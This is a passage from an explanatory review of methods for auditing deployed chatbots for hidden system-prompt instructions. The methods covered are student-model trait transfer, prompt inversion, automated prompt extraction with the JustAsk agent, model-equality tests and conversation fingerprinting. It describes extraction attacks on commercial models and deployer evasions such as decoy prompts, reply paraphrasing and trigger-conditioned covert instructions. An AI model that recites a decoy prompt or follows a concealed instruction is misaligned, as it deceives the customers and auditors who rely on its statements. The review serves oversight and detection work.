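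An auditor who has the student's weights can also look for the trait without questioning the student. Amjith and colleagues measured how far training had changed the student's weights along the direction representing each of 12,688 English words. For 24 of 30 students trained on number sequences, the word with the highest score was the teacher's favourite animal or colour, and for the other six it was among the top ten. When choosing from 30 options, the researchers identified the right one for 25 students using the weights, but for at most 17 using the probabilities of the students' answers to questions. So far the method finds only words and short phrases, and a hidden instruction such as WhatsApp's would be harder to recognise from a single word.

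### What an outside auditor would need

Prasanna and colleagues trained each student on about 32,000 replies, roughly 350 times the 92 replies in the earlier example of testing for one known instruction. An active auditor who sent one request a minute would need about 22 days to collect 32,000 replies. A passive auditor would also need the request behind each reply, because the student trains on pairs of requests and replies.

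The answers must be distinct. In another of their experiments, 16,000 different answers produced the 34 per cent animal preference, while 1,000 answers repeated 16 times produced 2 per cent. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the need for data to random error in the sampled text. More independent samples average the error out, but further training on the same samples amplifies it. The kind of answer also matters. Mathematics solutions alone carried too little of the preference, probably because, like short jokes, they leave few free choices.

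The main results came from students trained on the teacher's 20 most probable tokens at every position, but most deployed agents return only text. Training on text alone produced confessions less often, especially for the behaviours that were hardest to elicit.

The student's origin matters even more. When Prasanna and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same answers, it confessed 18 per cent of the time, less than the 22 per cent they got by questioning the teachers directly. Llama 3.1 70B, which shares the teachers' base model but had different fine-tuning, reached 63 per cent. An outsider therefore needs to know the agent's base model and be able to train it, but she doesn't need the exact version behind the agent. If the model is open, she can download it. If it is closed, she depends on the provider offering paid fine-tuning, which is how Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4o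 and GPT-4.1. She wouldn't get the weights, so she could only question the student, and the provider's terms may forbid training on outputs.

A student that shows no hidden trait is weak evidence that the agent has none, because the result depends heavily on how the auditor trains and tests the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. Students trained with the smallest low-rank adapter, an add-on that changes the model in very few ways, named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students trained by updating all their weights. Nief and colleagues had taken such failures to mean that the effect was an artifact of adapters, but Feng and colleagues also found the effect without an adapter when they used 500,000 sequences. The result also depends on the test prompt. In the wolf experiment, leaving out the system prompt used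 in training cut the rate from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

A deployed agent would add complications that these experiments avoided. Its replies also reflect its routine instructions, so the student would acquire the brand's tone along with any hidden aim, and a control student would need a similar routine prompt. The confession experiments covered only goals set by training, and the evidence for goals set by a system prompt comes mainly from simple preferences. A deployer could also weaken the signal by having another model rewrite each reply before sending it. When Prasanna and colleagues had the student model paraphrase the training answers, the animal preference fell from 34 to 5 per cent, but the student also gained much less mathematical skill.

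## Reconstructing the hidden prompt, from normal answers or by asking

A student model can show an auditor that an agent has some hidden preference, but not the text of the instruction. She can try to reconstruct that text from the agent's normal answers (prompt inversion) or get the agent to state it (prompt extraction). Both methods often recover a prompt's general purpose, but neither reliably recovers a single covert sentence, which is usually what she is looking for.

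### A learned reverse mapping

A language model turns a prompt into replies. Prompt inversion trains a second model, the inverter, to do the reverse. Researchers collect thousands of prompts, run a model under each one and record the replies, and the inverter learns to write the prompt when given the replies. By Bayes' rule, an ideal inverter would rank each candidate prompt *x* for the replies *y*₁ to *y*ₙ by

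P(*x* | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) ∝ P(*x*) · P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*)

The last factor is how probable the replies are under that prompt. P(*x*) is how common such a prompt is, which the inverter learns from its training examples. If the replies carry no information about some part of the prompt, the inverter's guess for that part depends only on P(*x*), so it fills in whatever prompts usually contain.

Researchers mostly report three scores. Exact match is the share of prompts that the inverter recovers word for word. Token overlap, or F1, combines the share of the reconstruction's tokens found in the original with the share of the original's tokens found in the reconstruction. Cosine similarity compares the two texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

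### From probabilities to plain text

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defined and named the problem. Its inverter, which later papers call logit2text, read the probabilities that Llama 2 assigned to each of 32,000 possible next tokens after the hidden prompt. These carry far more information than the one token the model picks. Replacing a word in the first sentence of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym still changed the probabilities of unlikely tokens much later in the text. From one such set of probabilities, the inverter recovered 27 per cent of prompts exactly for the base model and 23 per cent for the chat version. An inverter that read only the chat version's text recovered none exactly.

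*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called PILS, which reads the probabilities for many successive tokens because parts of a prompt may affect the reply only later. In one example, the prompt's words "felt" and "afraid" became recoverable only after several tokens of the reply. Storing every probability for every token would take too much space. But a model computes all its next-token probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, its final hidden state, so a small subset of the probabilities contains the same information. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 probabilities would replace 100,277. With PILS, exact recovery of coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat rose from 17 to 60 per cent.

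Most auditors of deployed agents can't use either method, because the agents return only text. Some APIs let developers raise the probability of a chosen token, and Morris and colleagues showed how to work out the hidden probabilities by doing this many times. Nazir and colleagues note that some providers have removed that option. The 17 per cent that PILS improved on came from output2prompt, which needs only text.

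### output2prompt step by step

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, built a version of output2prompt for system prompts as follows:

1. They collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 custom chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each.
2. They ran GPT-3.5 under these prompts and sent it four requests: for 16 sentences describing itself, 16 questions that a user could ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. This gave 64 short outputs per prompt.
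3. An encoder converted each output into vectors separately. Because it did not compare outputs with one another, its memory use grew in proportion to their number instead of the square of their number.
4. A decoder read all the vectors together and wrote the prompt one token at a time. Training adjusted the encoder and decoder to make the true prompt as probable as possible.

The inverter has only 222 million parameters and took four hours to train on one GPU. An auditor would send the agent the same four requests and give its answers to the inverter.

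On new prompts that GPT-3.5 had written in the same way, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 98 per cent and a token overlap of 74 per cent. The inverter also worked on models it had not been trained on, such as GPT-4, where the similarity was 97 per cent and the overlap 61 per cent. The overlap was only 38 per cent on 29 system prompts from real GPT Store chatbots.

Any customer could send the four requests, so the answers count as ordinary output. But a passive auditor is unlikely to find such answers among replies to other people. The requests are also about what the agent is for, so the answers are more likely to reveal the parts of a prompt that the deployer is happy to advertise. For example, an instruction about customers locked out of their accounts may not affect any of the 64 outputs.

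### Methods that need fewer outputs

Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, reconstruct the prompt without any training. They show GPT-3.5 five replies and ask it for five candidate prompts. They run each candidate and score it by how many words the new reply shares with the original five. GPT-3.5 then describes how the replies differ and revises the candidates, and the best ones go on to the next round. After five rounds and 230 queries, they take the top candidate as the reconstruction.

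Using several replies helps the method separate the prompt from details that happened to appear in one reply. When GPT-3.5 had only one reply about start-up ideas, it included "customer service" and "cybersecurity" in the reconstructed prompt, although the original mentioned neither. But five replies help little if they are all the same. One system prompt told the model to use text characters to draw any object the user named, and to write nothing else. From five identical drawings of a cat, the method reconstructed the user's request for that drawing but missed the deployer's rule.

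*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the target model itself as the decoder. The researchers hypothesise that the internal representations that lead from a prompt to its replies can also lead back to the prompt. They train only an encoder, which converts replies into input for the target model. The method uses one reply to recover a user prompt and eight to recover a system prompt, and it matches output2prompt with 20 to 30 per cent of the training data. However, it needs the target model's weights, so an outsider could use it only on agents built on open models.

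In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a model from scratch on text with its tokens reversed, so it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given a reply, the model generates the prompt that came before it, from end to start. The target model supplies the training text by writing a passage from each token in its vocabulary. This backward model then trains on 400 real prompts and their replies, after which it needs only one reply to reconstruct a prompt.

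Suhail and colleagues report an "exact" score of 64.8 per cent on 100 short user prompts for the small model Qwen3 0.6B. The score for Llama 2 Chat was 17 per cent. The score probably counts tokens in the right position. It can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, because those prompts alone would bring Qwen3's average token overlap to at least 64.8 per cent, and the paper gives 63.6.

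### User prompts and system prompts

The next table covers prompts typed by users, which are mostly short. On the mixed instructions, the three methods were tested on the same kind of prompts. Ye and colleagues ran both methods on the eight instruction sets. The other rows come from the papers that introduced each method, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Test | Method | What it reads | Exact match | Token overlap | Cosine similarity |
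|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, mixed instructions | logit2text | Probabilities for one token | 23% | 76% | 94% |
| Llama 2 Chat, mixed instructions | PILS | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51% | 89% | – |
| Llama 2 Chat, mixed instructions | output2prompt | 64 replies | 21% | 80% | 97% |
| Llama 2 Chat, eight instruction sets | output2prompt | One reply | 4% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 2 Chat, eight instruction sets | Latent space method | One reply | 10% | 66% | 82% |
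| GPT-3.5, 100 varied prompts | Reverse Prompt Engineering | Five replies | – | – | 90% or 71% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, short chat requests | PTP | One reply | Unclear | 64% | 86% |

An auditor of a deployed agent needs its system prompt. For Llama 2 Chat, the figures for synthetic prompts come from Ye and colleagues, and those for real prompts come from Nazir and colleagues.

| Test | Method | Exact match | Token overlap | Cosine similarity |
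|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, GPT-3.5 | output2prompt | – | 74% | 98% |
| Synthetic prompts, Llama 2 Chat | logit2text | 0% | 42% | 67% |
| Synthetic prompts, Llama 2 Chat | output2prompt | 0% | 50% | 91% |
| Synthetic prompts, Llama 2 Chat | Latent space method | 0.4% | 53% | 93% |
| Real GPT Store prompts, GPT-3.5 | output2prompt | – | 38% | 90% |
| Real GPT Store prompts, Llama 2 Chat | output2prompt | – | 32% | – |
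| Real GPT Store prompts, Llama 2 Chat | PILS | – | 34% | – |

The 0.4 per cent is two prompts out of 500. Length explains part of the gap. If an inverter has a 98 per cent chance of getting each token right, it recovers a 25-token prompt exactly about 60 per cent of the time, but a 200-token prompt less than 2 per cent of the time. Length can't explain all of it, because token overlap is also much lower for real system prompts. Nazir and colleagues suggest that training discourages models from revealing their system prompts. A system prompt also affects the reply less directly, since the reply has to answer whatever the user asked.

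The latent space method recovers 10 per cent of user prompts exactly but only 0.4 per cent of system prompts. Its cosine similarity is nonetheless higher on system prompts, at 93 per cent compared with 82 per cent on user prompts. This may be because system prompts for chatbots resemble one another, so even a loose description of a chatbot's role is close in meaning to the original.

### Cloning a prompt's effects

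In *Uncovering Prompt Elements* (2025), Qian, Peng and colleagues tried to copy what a prompt does instead of recovering its wording. They analysed 170 public system prompts and found recurring elements, such as a role, a tone, a goal, steps and constraints. For each element, they wrote harmless questions likely to reveal it. For example, a cheerful baking assistant listed its warm tone and sense of humour when asked why it was so pleasant to talk to. They grouped similar sentences from the replies, kept one from each group and combined these into a cloned prompt. A language model then compared the clone's replies with the original's and suggested edits.

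Qian and colleagues tested the clones on 282 questions where the system prompt changed the reply. The clones' replies had a median similarity of 0.74 to replies under the original prompt, which rose to 0.76 after editing. The same model with no system prompt scored 0.68. The "up to 85%" similarity in the paper's abstract uses the best match among several sampled replies, and by that measure the model with no prompt scored 76%. The original prompt's score is fixed at 1, although two replies under that prompt would also differ, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from errors in the clone.

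A company that wants to imitate a rival's chatbot may be satisfied with such a clone. An auditor would learn from it only the agent's role and manner, which she could already see. If the original prompt also banned referrals to regulators, a clone without that ban would score just as well unless some of the test questions came from customers with complaints.

### A close match can lack the covert sentence

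Suppose a support bot's prompt has 600 words, 12 of which are WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator, and an inverter recovers the other 588 perfectly and adds nothing. Every word of the reconstruction is in the original, and it contains 98 per cent of the original's words, so its token overlap, which combines the two measures, is 99 per cent. No published method comes close to this on system prompts. An auditor who read the reconstruction would still miss the instruction about regulators and find nothing wrong with the bot.

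A second reconstruction contains the 12 words but only half of the rest of the prompt. It is the one she needs, but its overlap is 68 per cent. A third that left out only the word "not" from that instruction would score 99.9 per cent but reverse the instruction's meaning.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness, and its scale is hard to interpret. When Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few examples and asked it to infer prompts from Llama 2's most probable tokens, its guesses had a token overlap of only 25 per cent but a cosine similarity of 79 per cent. Reverse Prompt Engineering's scores of 90 and 71 per cent come from measuring the same reconstructions with two different embedding models. Nazir and colleagues left out cosine similarity because scores tend to be very high whatever the method.

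Zhang and colleagues' tests of output2prompt show that a reconstruction can omit much of a prompt and still score almost as high. For prompts averaging 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged only 204 tokens, but their cosine similarity was 97.4 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent for prompts of the usual length. For prompts of 108 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 173 tokens, so the inverter must have added text. An auditor could therefore accuse a deployer over a sentence that the inverter added because similar prompts often contain it.

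Conditional instructions are especially easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that tells the agent to act as a historian, but to become a futurist if the user enters the word "CHANGE". Without that keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instruction. Likewise, if a covert instruction's activation condition never occurred in the outputs given to the inverter, the inverter can only guess at the instruction from P(*x*).

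None of these studies scores the recovery of individual instructions. Qian and colleagues divide prompts into elements but score whole replies. To measure what matters for an audit, researchers would have to list the instructions in each prompt and count how many the inverter recovered, missed, reversed or invented. They could also plant a covert sentence in half the prompts and test whether the reconstructions reveal which half.

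### Asking the agent for its prompt

Prompt extraction can recover the system prompt's exact wording, including instructions whose conditions no user has met, because the agent has the whole prompt in its input. Extraction usually takes adversarial questions, which the deployer may notice or block. Prompt inversion works from the agent's answers to normal requests, which are much harder to filter out.

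In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated extraction with an AI agent called JustAsk. The agent chooses from a fixed set of 28 conversational approaches, some using a single message and others a longer exchange. It favours approaches that have worked on the model it is targeting, but also tries ones it has seldom used. In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran it on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts for each. They report success on all 41, including 33 that needed only a single request.

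For most of these models, nobody outside the provider had the true prompt, so Zheng and colleagues measured how well repeated extractions agreed. They asked twice using the same approach, asked again using a different one, and compared the embeddings of the answers. If the average similarity was at least 0.7, they counted the extraction as a success. They chose this threshold after examining the scores. Of the 41 models, 30 would have passed at 0.8 and only 19 at 0.85.

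Of the 41 models classified in *Just Ask*, only Grok gave what the researchers classed as verbatim text. Another 12 described specific rules and priorities in detail. The remaining 28, or 68 per cent, gave only a basic identity and general guidelines, such as being helpful, harmless and honest. These results are more modest than the "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" described in the paper's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

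Models learn to describe themselves in such terms during training, so they could give such answers consistently even without a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service where developers normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some of the models may have had no hidden prompt, or only a short one from the provider. It would have helped to ask the same questions of models known to have an empty system prompt and measure how well those answers agreed.

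Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, and six of these never named the right one. Microsoft's Phi-4 claimed under one approach to be an OpenAI model, even though it had the highest agreement between repeated answers of the ten models in the paper's main results.

The evidence is better where the true prompt is available. JustAsk's text for Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to xAI's published prompt and included details about xAI's products that would be hard to guess. Its text for a file-exploring component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered from the program's code. Both versions forbade the component from creating, changing or deleting files. For two other programming tools with public prompts, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, JustAsk scored 0.87 and 0.67.

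On the same two tools, the inversion method of Zhang and colleagues scored 0.57 and 0.31. In a separate test with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and three attempts per method, JustAsk scored 0.73 on GPT-4o and inversion scored 0.36. This test disadvantages inversion because output2prompt writes only about 200 tokens. Ye and colleagues found that inversion did better on the older Llama 2 Chat, where twelve fixed requests for the prompt gave an average token overlap of 24 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for output2prompt. Extraction probably works better now because JustAsk adapts to each model and newer models are better at repeating or describing their input.

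Telling the models not to reveal the prompt offered little protection. In tests on four leading models with prompts that Zheng and colleagues wrote, this instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted and original prompts from 0.72 to 0.68. A much longer warning, which described the different extraction approaches and how to respond to them, lowered it to 0.59. At such scores, an extraction may convey what the prompt is about but miss a given sentence.

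### Checking a prompt that the agent has stated

An auditor who has extracted a prompt can ask for it again in fresh conversations, from different accounts and with different questions. If the agent makes up the text each time, the wording should vary. Even if an agent inventing its prompt had a 90 per cent chance of repeating each word of its earlier version, the chance of it repeating 100 words unchanged would be about one in 38,000. Word-for-word agreement over a long passage is much stronger evidence than the agreement in meaning that Zheng and colleagues measured. But it only shows that the agent is reproducing some fixed text, which may be an old prompt it memorised in training.

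The auditor can compare the extracted text with any published prompt. For a program that runs on the user's computer, she may also find the prompt in the program's files. A match shows that her method can recover real text from that agent. It is weaker evidence about the prompt now in use, because the published version may have been in the model's training data. If the extracted text has a line that the published prompt lacks, the agent may have invented it, or it may be an undisclosed instruction. She can't dismiss the line just because it is unpublished, since the published history of Grok's prompts lacked a line that xAI itself later quoted.

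She can then test whether the agent behaves as the stated prompt requires. The most useful instructions to test are those few other agents would have. In one example from Qian and colleagues, a baking assistant has instructions to answer "NO WAY" to anything off topic. If the auditor asks about car tyres and gets that answer, she has good evidence that the instruction is real. She would learn almost nothing from a friendly reply to a question about biscuits, because most assistants would give one. If she has a reference model, she can run it with the stated prompt and use statistical tests to compare its replies with the agent's.

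The instruction that Zeynep Tufekci got from Grok in May 2025 only partly passes this behavioural test, because it fits the topic of Grok's replies but not the scepticism in one of them.

A deployer can also give the agent a decoy, a harmless prompt to recite when someone asks for its instructions. The agent would copy the decoy from its input every time, so its answers to repeated requests would agree almost perfectly and look more reliable than an honest agent's paraphrase. If the decoy contained all the routine instructions and left out only the covert one, most behavioural tests would support it too, because a reference model running the decoy would differ from the agent only when the covert instruction's activation condition was met. An auditor who suspects that a support bot steers people away from regulators therefore has to compare the bot's replies with the reference model's for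 customers who have complaints, even if the stated prompt contains no such instruction and the rest of it matches the bot's behaviour.

The prompt a bot gives when asked can be genuine but incomplete. WhatsApp's instructions were in its help pages. If its support bot retrieves a page only when it is relevant to a customer's question, the instructions would not be in the bot's input at the start of a conversation. An auditor who asked for the prompt at that point could receive an accurate copy without the line about regulators. To get that line, she would have to bring up a lost phone before asking for the prompt.

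## Matching agents by behaviour without reading their prompts

An auditor can compare two agents without recovering the text of either prompt. Researchers have developed tests for whether an agent still behaves as it did last month, whether it behaves like a reference model running the published prompt, and whether two scam accounts belong to the same agent. These tests can show that two sets of replies differ, but not why.

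### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether companies that sell access to a model run the model they advertise. A company can save money by, for example, quantising the model, which means storing its weights less precisely. The auditor sends the same requests to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each request from both.

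To measure how far apart the two sets of replies are, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function *k* that scores how alike two replies are:

MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are replies from the service, and E is the average over all such pairs. If replies from different sources are as alike as replies from the same source, the MMD is close to zero. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two replies to the same request have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy always answers "Yes, of course", the service always answers "Yes, we can", and each word is one token. Replies from the same source then match at three positions and replies from different sources match at one, so the MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4.

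Two sets of replies from the same model also differ by chance, so Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets from the trusted copy and recorded the MMD each time. If the service's MMD exceeds 95 per cent of these values, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same. With 25 requests and an average of ten replies to each, it detected models that were quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words) 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case. More than half of the time, it also detected a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on programming examples, although the requests only asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages, so a change made for one purpose can be detectable in unrelated replies.

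In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version of the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which developers send requests. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which offered four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded that company. The test could not identify what the flagged companies had changed, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that could alter the output.

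An auditor can use the same test to look for changes over time by comparing an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable word. Then they searched for requests where two first words are almost exactly tied and the answer still varies. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. By sending five such requests three times each, they detected small changes to the weights with an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, and at that price Gao and colleagues' test reached an AUC of only 0.61.

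Such changes are common. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which used token probabilities instead of text, reported 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints.

### Adding a prompt to an unchanged model

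All these tests are meant to detect a change of model, but a hidden prompt can also trigger them. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared each of five small open models with itself, with and without a system message. Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model in three of the five cases when the message was a single space, three when it was "You are a helpful assistant", and four when it was a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens.

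These ten rejections in 15 comparisons are false alarms for someone checking the model's identity, but correct detections for an auditor interested in prompts, because the model's input had changed. But since a single space can trigger the test, a rejection is very weak evidence of what the added text contains.

Wang and colleagues propose a test whose results depend little on the prompt. They give the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several equivalent tools for it, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. It raised one false alarm in the 15 comparisons with an added system message. An auditor could combine the two tests. If an agent's text has changed but its choice of tools has not, the deployer has probably kept the model and altered the prompt or some other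 setting. The auditor would need developer access, though, because she has to supply the list of tools.

The results on nine real endpoints were harder to interpret, because nobody outside the providers knows which of them served a different model. Five appeared to have a hidden prompt, since the provider counted more input tokens than Wang and colleagues had sent. The text test flagged all five, but it also flagged three of the other four. The tool test flagged one endpoint in each group.

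### Testing for a known prompt

An auditor who has a candidate prompt, perhaps one that the deployer published or the agent recited, can test whether the agent is running it. Researchers call this prompt membership inference, a name that Levin and colleagues used in the title of a 2025 paper. She runs a reference model under the candidate prompt and compares its replies with the agent's. To decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, she can use a permutation test:

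1. Send the same requests to the agent and to the reference model, and collect several replies to each from both.
2. Calculate a statistic, such as the MMD, that measures how far apart the two sets are.
3. For each request, pool the replies from both sources, shuffle them, deal them into two new groups of the original sizes and recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat the shuffling about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5 per cent, reject the idea that the agent and the reference model behave alike.

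Suppose the auditor poses as a locked-out user ten times with the agent and ten times with the reference model. The reference model mentions a regulator in eight of its answers and the agent in two. If the source made no difference, randomly dividing the 20 answers into two groups of ten would produce a split at least this uneven only 2.3 per cent of the time. She can conclude that the agent isn't the reference model running the published prompt.

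Wang and colleagues, who use this procedure to compare tool choices, point out that shuffling keeps false alarms at the chosen rate however few samples there are. But with few samples, the test can easily miss a real difference. With five answers from each source and the same proportions, four mentions against one, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 21 per cent of the time. The test would not detect a difference, but that would be poor evidence that the agent runs the published prompt.

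Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, developed a looser test for companies that suspect a rival of copying their prompt. They average the embeddings of three replies to each request, then check whether the suspect's replies are closer to the original prompt's replies than those from an unrelated prompt in the same field. When the suspect used a paraphrase of the original prompt, the average AUC for a single request was 0.88 on the same model and 0.73 on a different one. On Claude, the AUC stayed at 0.89 or above even after another model completely rewrote the prompt.

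Chen and colleagues send 25 requests and declare the suspect a copy if it is closer on more than half of them. They calculate that this rule detects over 99.9 per cent of copies. However, they also expect the gap between the two similarities to average about zero for an innocent agent. Such an agent would be closer on roughly half of the requests by chance, so the rule would flag about half of all innocent agents. Requiring the suspect to be closer on at least 18 requests would reduce false alarms to about 2 per cent, but it would detect only about 85 per cent of copies at the 78.6 per cent success rate they report for single requests. Both figures assume that the requests are independent.

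A single added sentence can defeat the test on short outputs. When Chen and colleagues put an instruction to use a formal academic tone before a copied prompt, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.55 on a task of briefly judging whether one sentence follows from another. It hardly changed on general knowledge questions. However, a test that tolerates complete rewriting would probably still report a match if a deployer added one covert instruction about regulators to a published prompt.

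### Naming the base model and the prompt

Many methods in earlier sections require the auditor to know which base model an agent runs on. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tried to identify it from ordinary conversation. A small language model played the customer and talked to agents about 70 topics, such as booking a flight, returning a damaged item or persuading a friend to join a charity run. The study used 240,000 conversations with agents that combined six base models with 40 system prompts.

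White and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word and character frequencies, along with 29 style features such as sentence length and the use of dashes. It correctly identified which of six base models had produced the text 98 per cent of the time. It also distinguished the two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, with about 95 per cent accuracy. The training and test conversations seem to have come from the same collection of prompts and topics, so accuracy could be lower for an agent with an unfamiliar prompt. The classifier would also misidentify any agent that runs on a model outside those six.

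Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identified models from much simpler requests, such as picking a letter, number or colour from a list. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and they recorded these tendencies for 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. To identify the model behind an unknown service, they calculated how probable its answers would be for each recorded model and chose the model with the highest probability. This was highly accurate in simulations. A related test of whether a service runs the model it claims took 250 requests and cost at most five cents for the four models whose costs they estimated. For those models, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

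The system prompt is harder to identify. When White and colleagues' classifier had to choose between two known prompts, its average accuracy ranged from 78 to 97 per cent, depending on the base model. With 20 prompts to choose from, its accuracy was highest for GPT-4o mini, at 63 per cent, and was about 21 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and the two GPT-OSS models. Random guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

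Accuracy also depends on how the prompts differ. White and colleagues wrote four variants of each of five prompts and tested whether the classifier could tell each variant from the original. It could do so nearly 99 per cent of the time for a short summary, but less than 80 per cent of the time for a paraphrase or a version with only the first and last sentences. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These results are for attribution, and White and colleagues don't report corresponding ones for their fingerprinting method.

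### Comparing conversations under unknown prompts

Attribution needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for every combination of model and prompt, which an auditor can't collect for prompts she has never seen. White and colleagues' fingerprinting method avoids this by estimating whether the same agent produced two given conversations. Its classifier is a cross-encoder, a neural network that processes both texts together and can compare them word by word. The researchers trained it on pairs of conversations under 15 prompts and tested it on five others. The conversations in each test pair shared a topic and base model, so only the prompt could differ.

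| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| One pair of conversations, unseen prompts | 0.77 |
| Five conversations per agent | 0.82 |
| 50 conversations per agent | 0.94 |
| One pair, unseen prompts and unseen base models | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, only the first reply in each conversation | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, first two replies | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, first three replies | 0.87 |

For comparison, a version of Gao and colleagues' test reached only 0.60 on single pairs. The original test wasn't designed for this task, since it normally uses several replies to each of 25 requests.

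The paper gives two inconsistent sets of error rates. In the less favourable set, the classifier recognised 37 per cent of matching pairs and wrongly matched 9.5 per cent of different ones when it compared one conversation per agent. With 50 conversations per agent, it recognised 76 per cent and wrongly matched 7 per cent. In the other set, it recognised 46 per cent with one conversation and 96 per cent with 50, and false matches were just under 5 per cent in both cases. The two sets may reflect different ways of combining conversations, but that can't explain why they differ for one conversation per agent, where there is nothing to combine. Under either set of error rates, comparing one conversation from each agent doesn't provide enough evidence to accuse anyone.

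The opening turns of a conversation are the most informative. In conversations with 24 turns, the classifier scored 0.88 on the first three turns and 0.77 on later stretches, perhaps because the replies increasingly depend on what the customer has said. Combining the predictions from the later stretches by vote raised the score to 0.82. An auditor may therefore learn more from many short conversations than from a few long ones.

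A deployer could try to hide the fingerprint by having another model rewrite each reply. When GPT-4o mini did this for an agent running on GPT-4.1 nano, the AUC fell by 0.10, but comparing ten pairs of conversations still gave an AUC of 0.94. Rewriting was far more effective against the hidden preferences that Prasanna and colleagues tried to pass on to a student model. White and colleagues suggest that their classifier relies more on the content of replies than on their style, and a faithful rewrite keeps the content. Removing punctuation or changing the agent's temperature lowered the AUC by less than 0.03.

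Most of the prompts in these experiments described a manner of speaking, such as that of a motivational coach or a tactful diplomat, which made them unusually easy to tell apart because manner affects nearly every reply. A covert goal would more likely change what the agent recommends to some customers without changing its manner. The five test prompts also form only ten different pairs, so the thousands of test conversations give little evidence of how well the method would work on other kinds of prompt.

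### Airline chatbots and suspected scammers

White and colleagues also tested the classifier on agents whose prompts they did not know. They held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chatbots, then used the classifier to predict whether two conversations came from the same chatbot. In the strictest version of the test, they removed the airlines' names, replaced destinations and flight details, and left out the first turn. The AUC was 0.87 for a single comparison and 0.93 when they combined 50 comparisons by vote.

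The second test used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. Comparing a single pair of conversations gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original text, largely because scammers often repeat messages word for word. Removing messages that appeared in both conversations lowered the AUC to 0.81. The paper's introduction gives 0.87 for scammers but doesn't specify the test conditions. The 0.81 figure is the one to use because the paper explicitly reports it for the stricter test.

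In both tests, the labels identify a whole agent, not its prompt. Two airlines' chatbots can differ in their base model, baggage rules, retrieved documents and surrounding software, and any of these could help the classifier tell them apart. With only five airlines, the result may also depend on which ones White and colleagues chose. The scammers were labelled by account, but a person may have written some or all of an account's messages, and one account may switch prompts. One criminal group may also run the same prompt on many accounts, and a classifier that correctly recognised the shared prompt would then be marked wrong.

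### What a match or a mismatch shows

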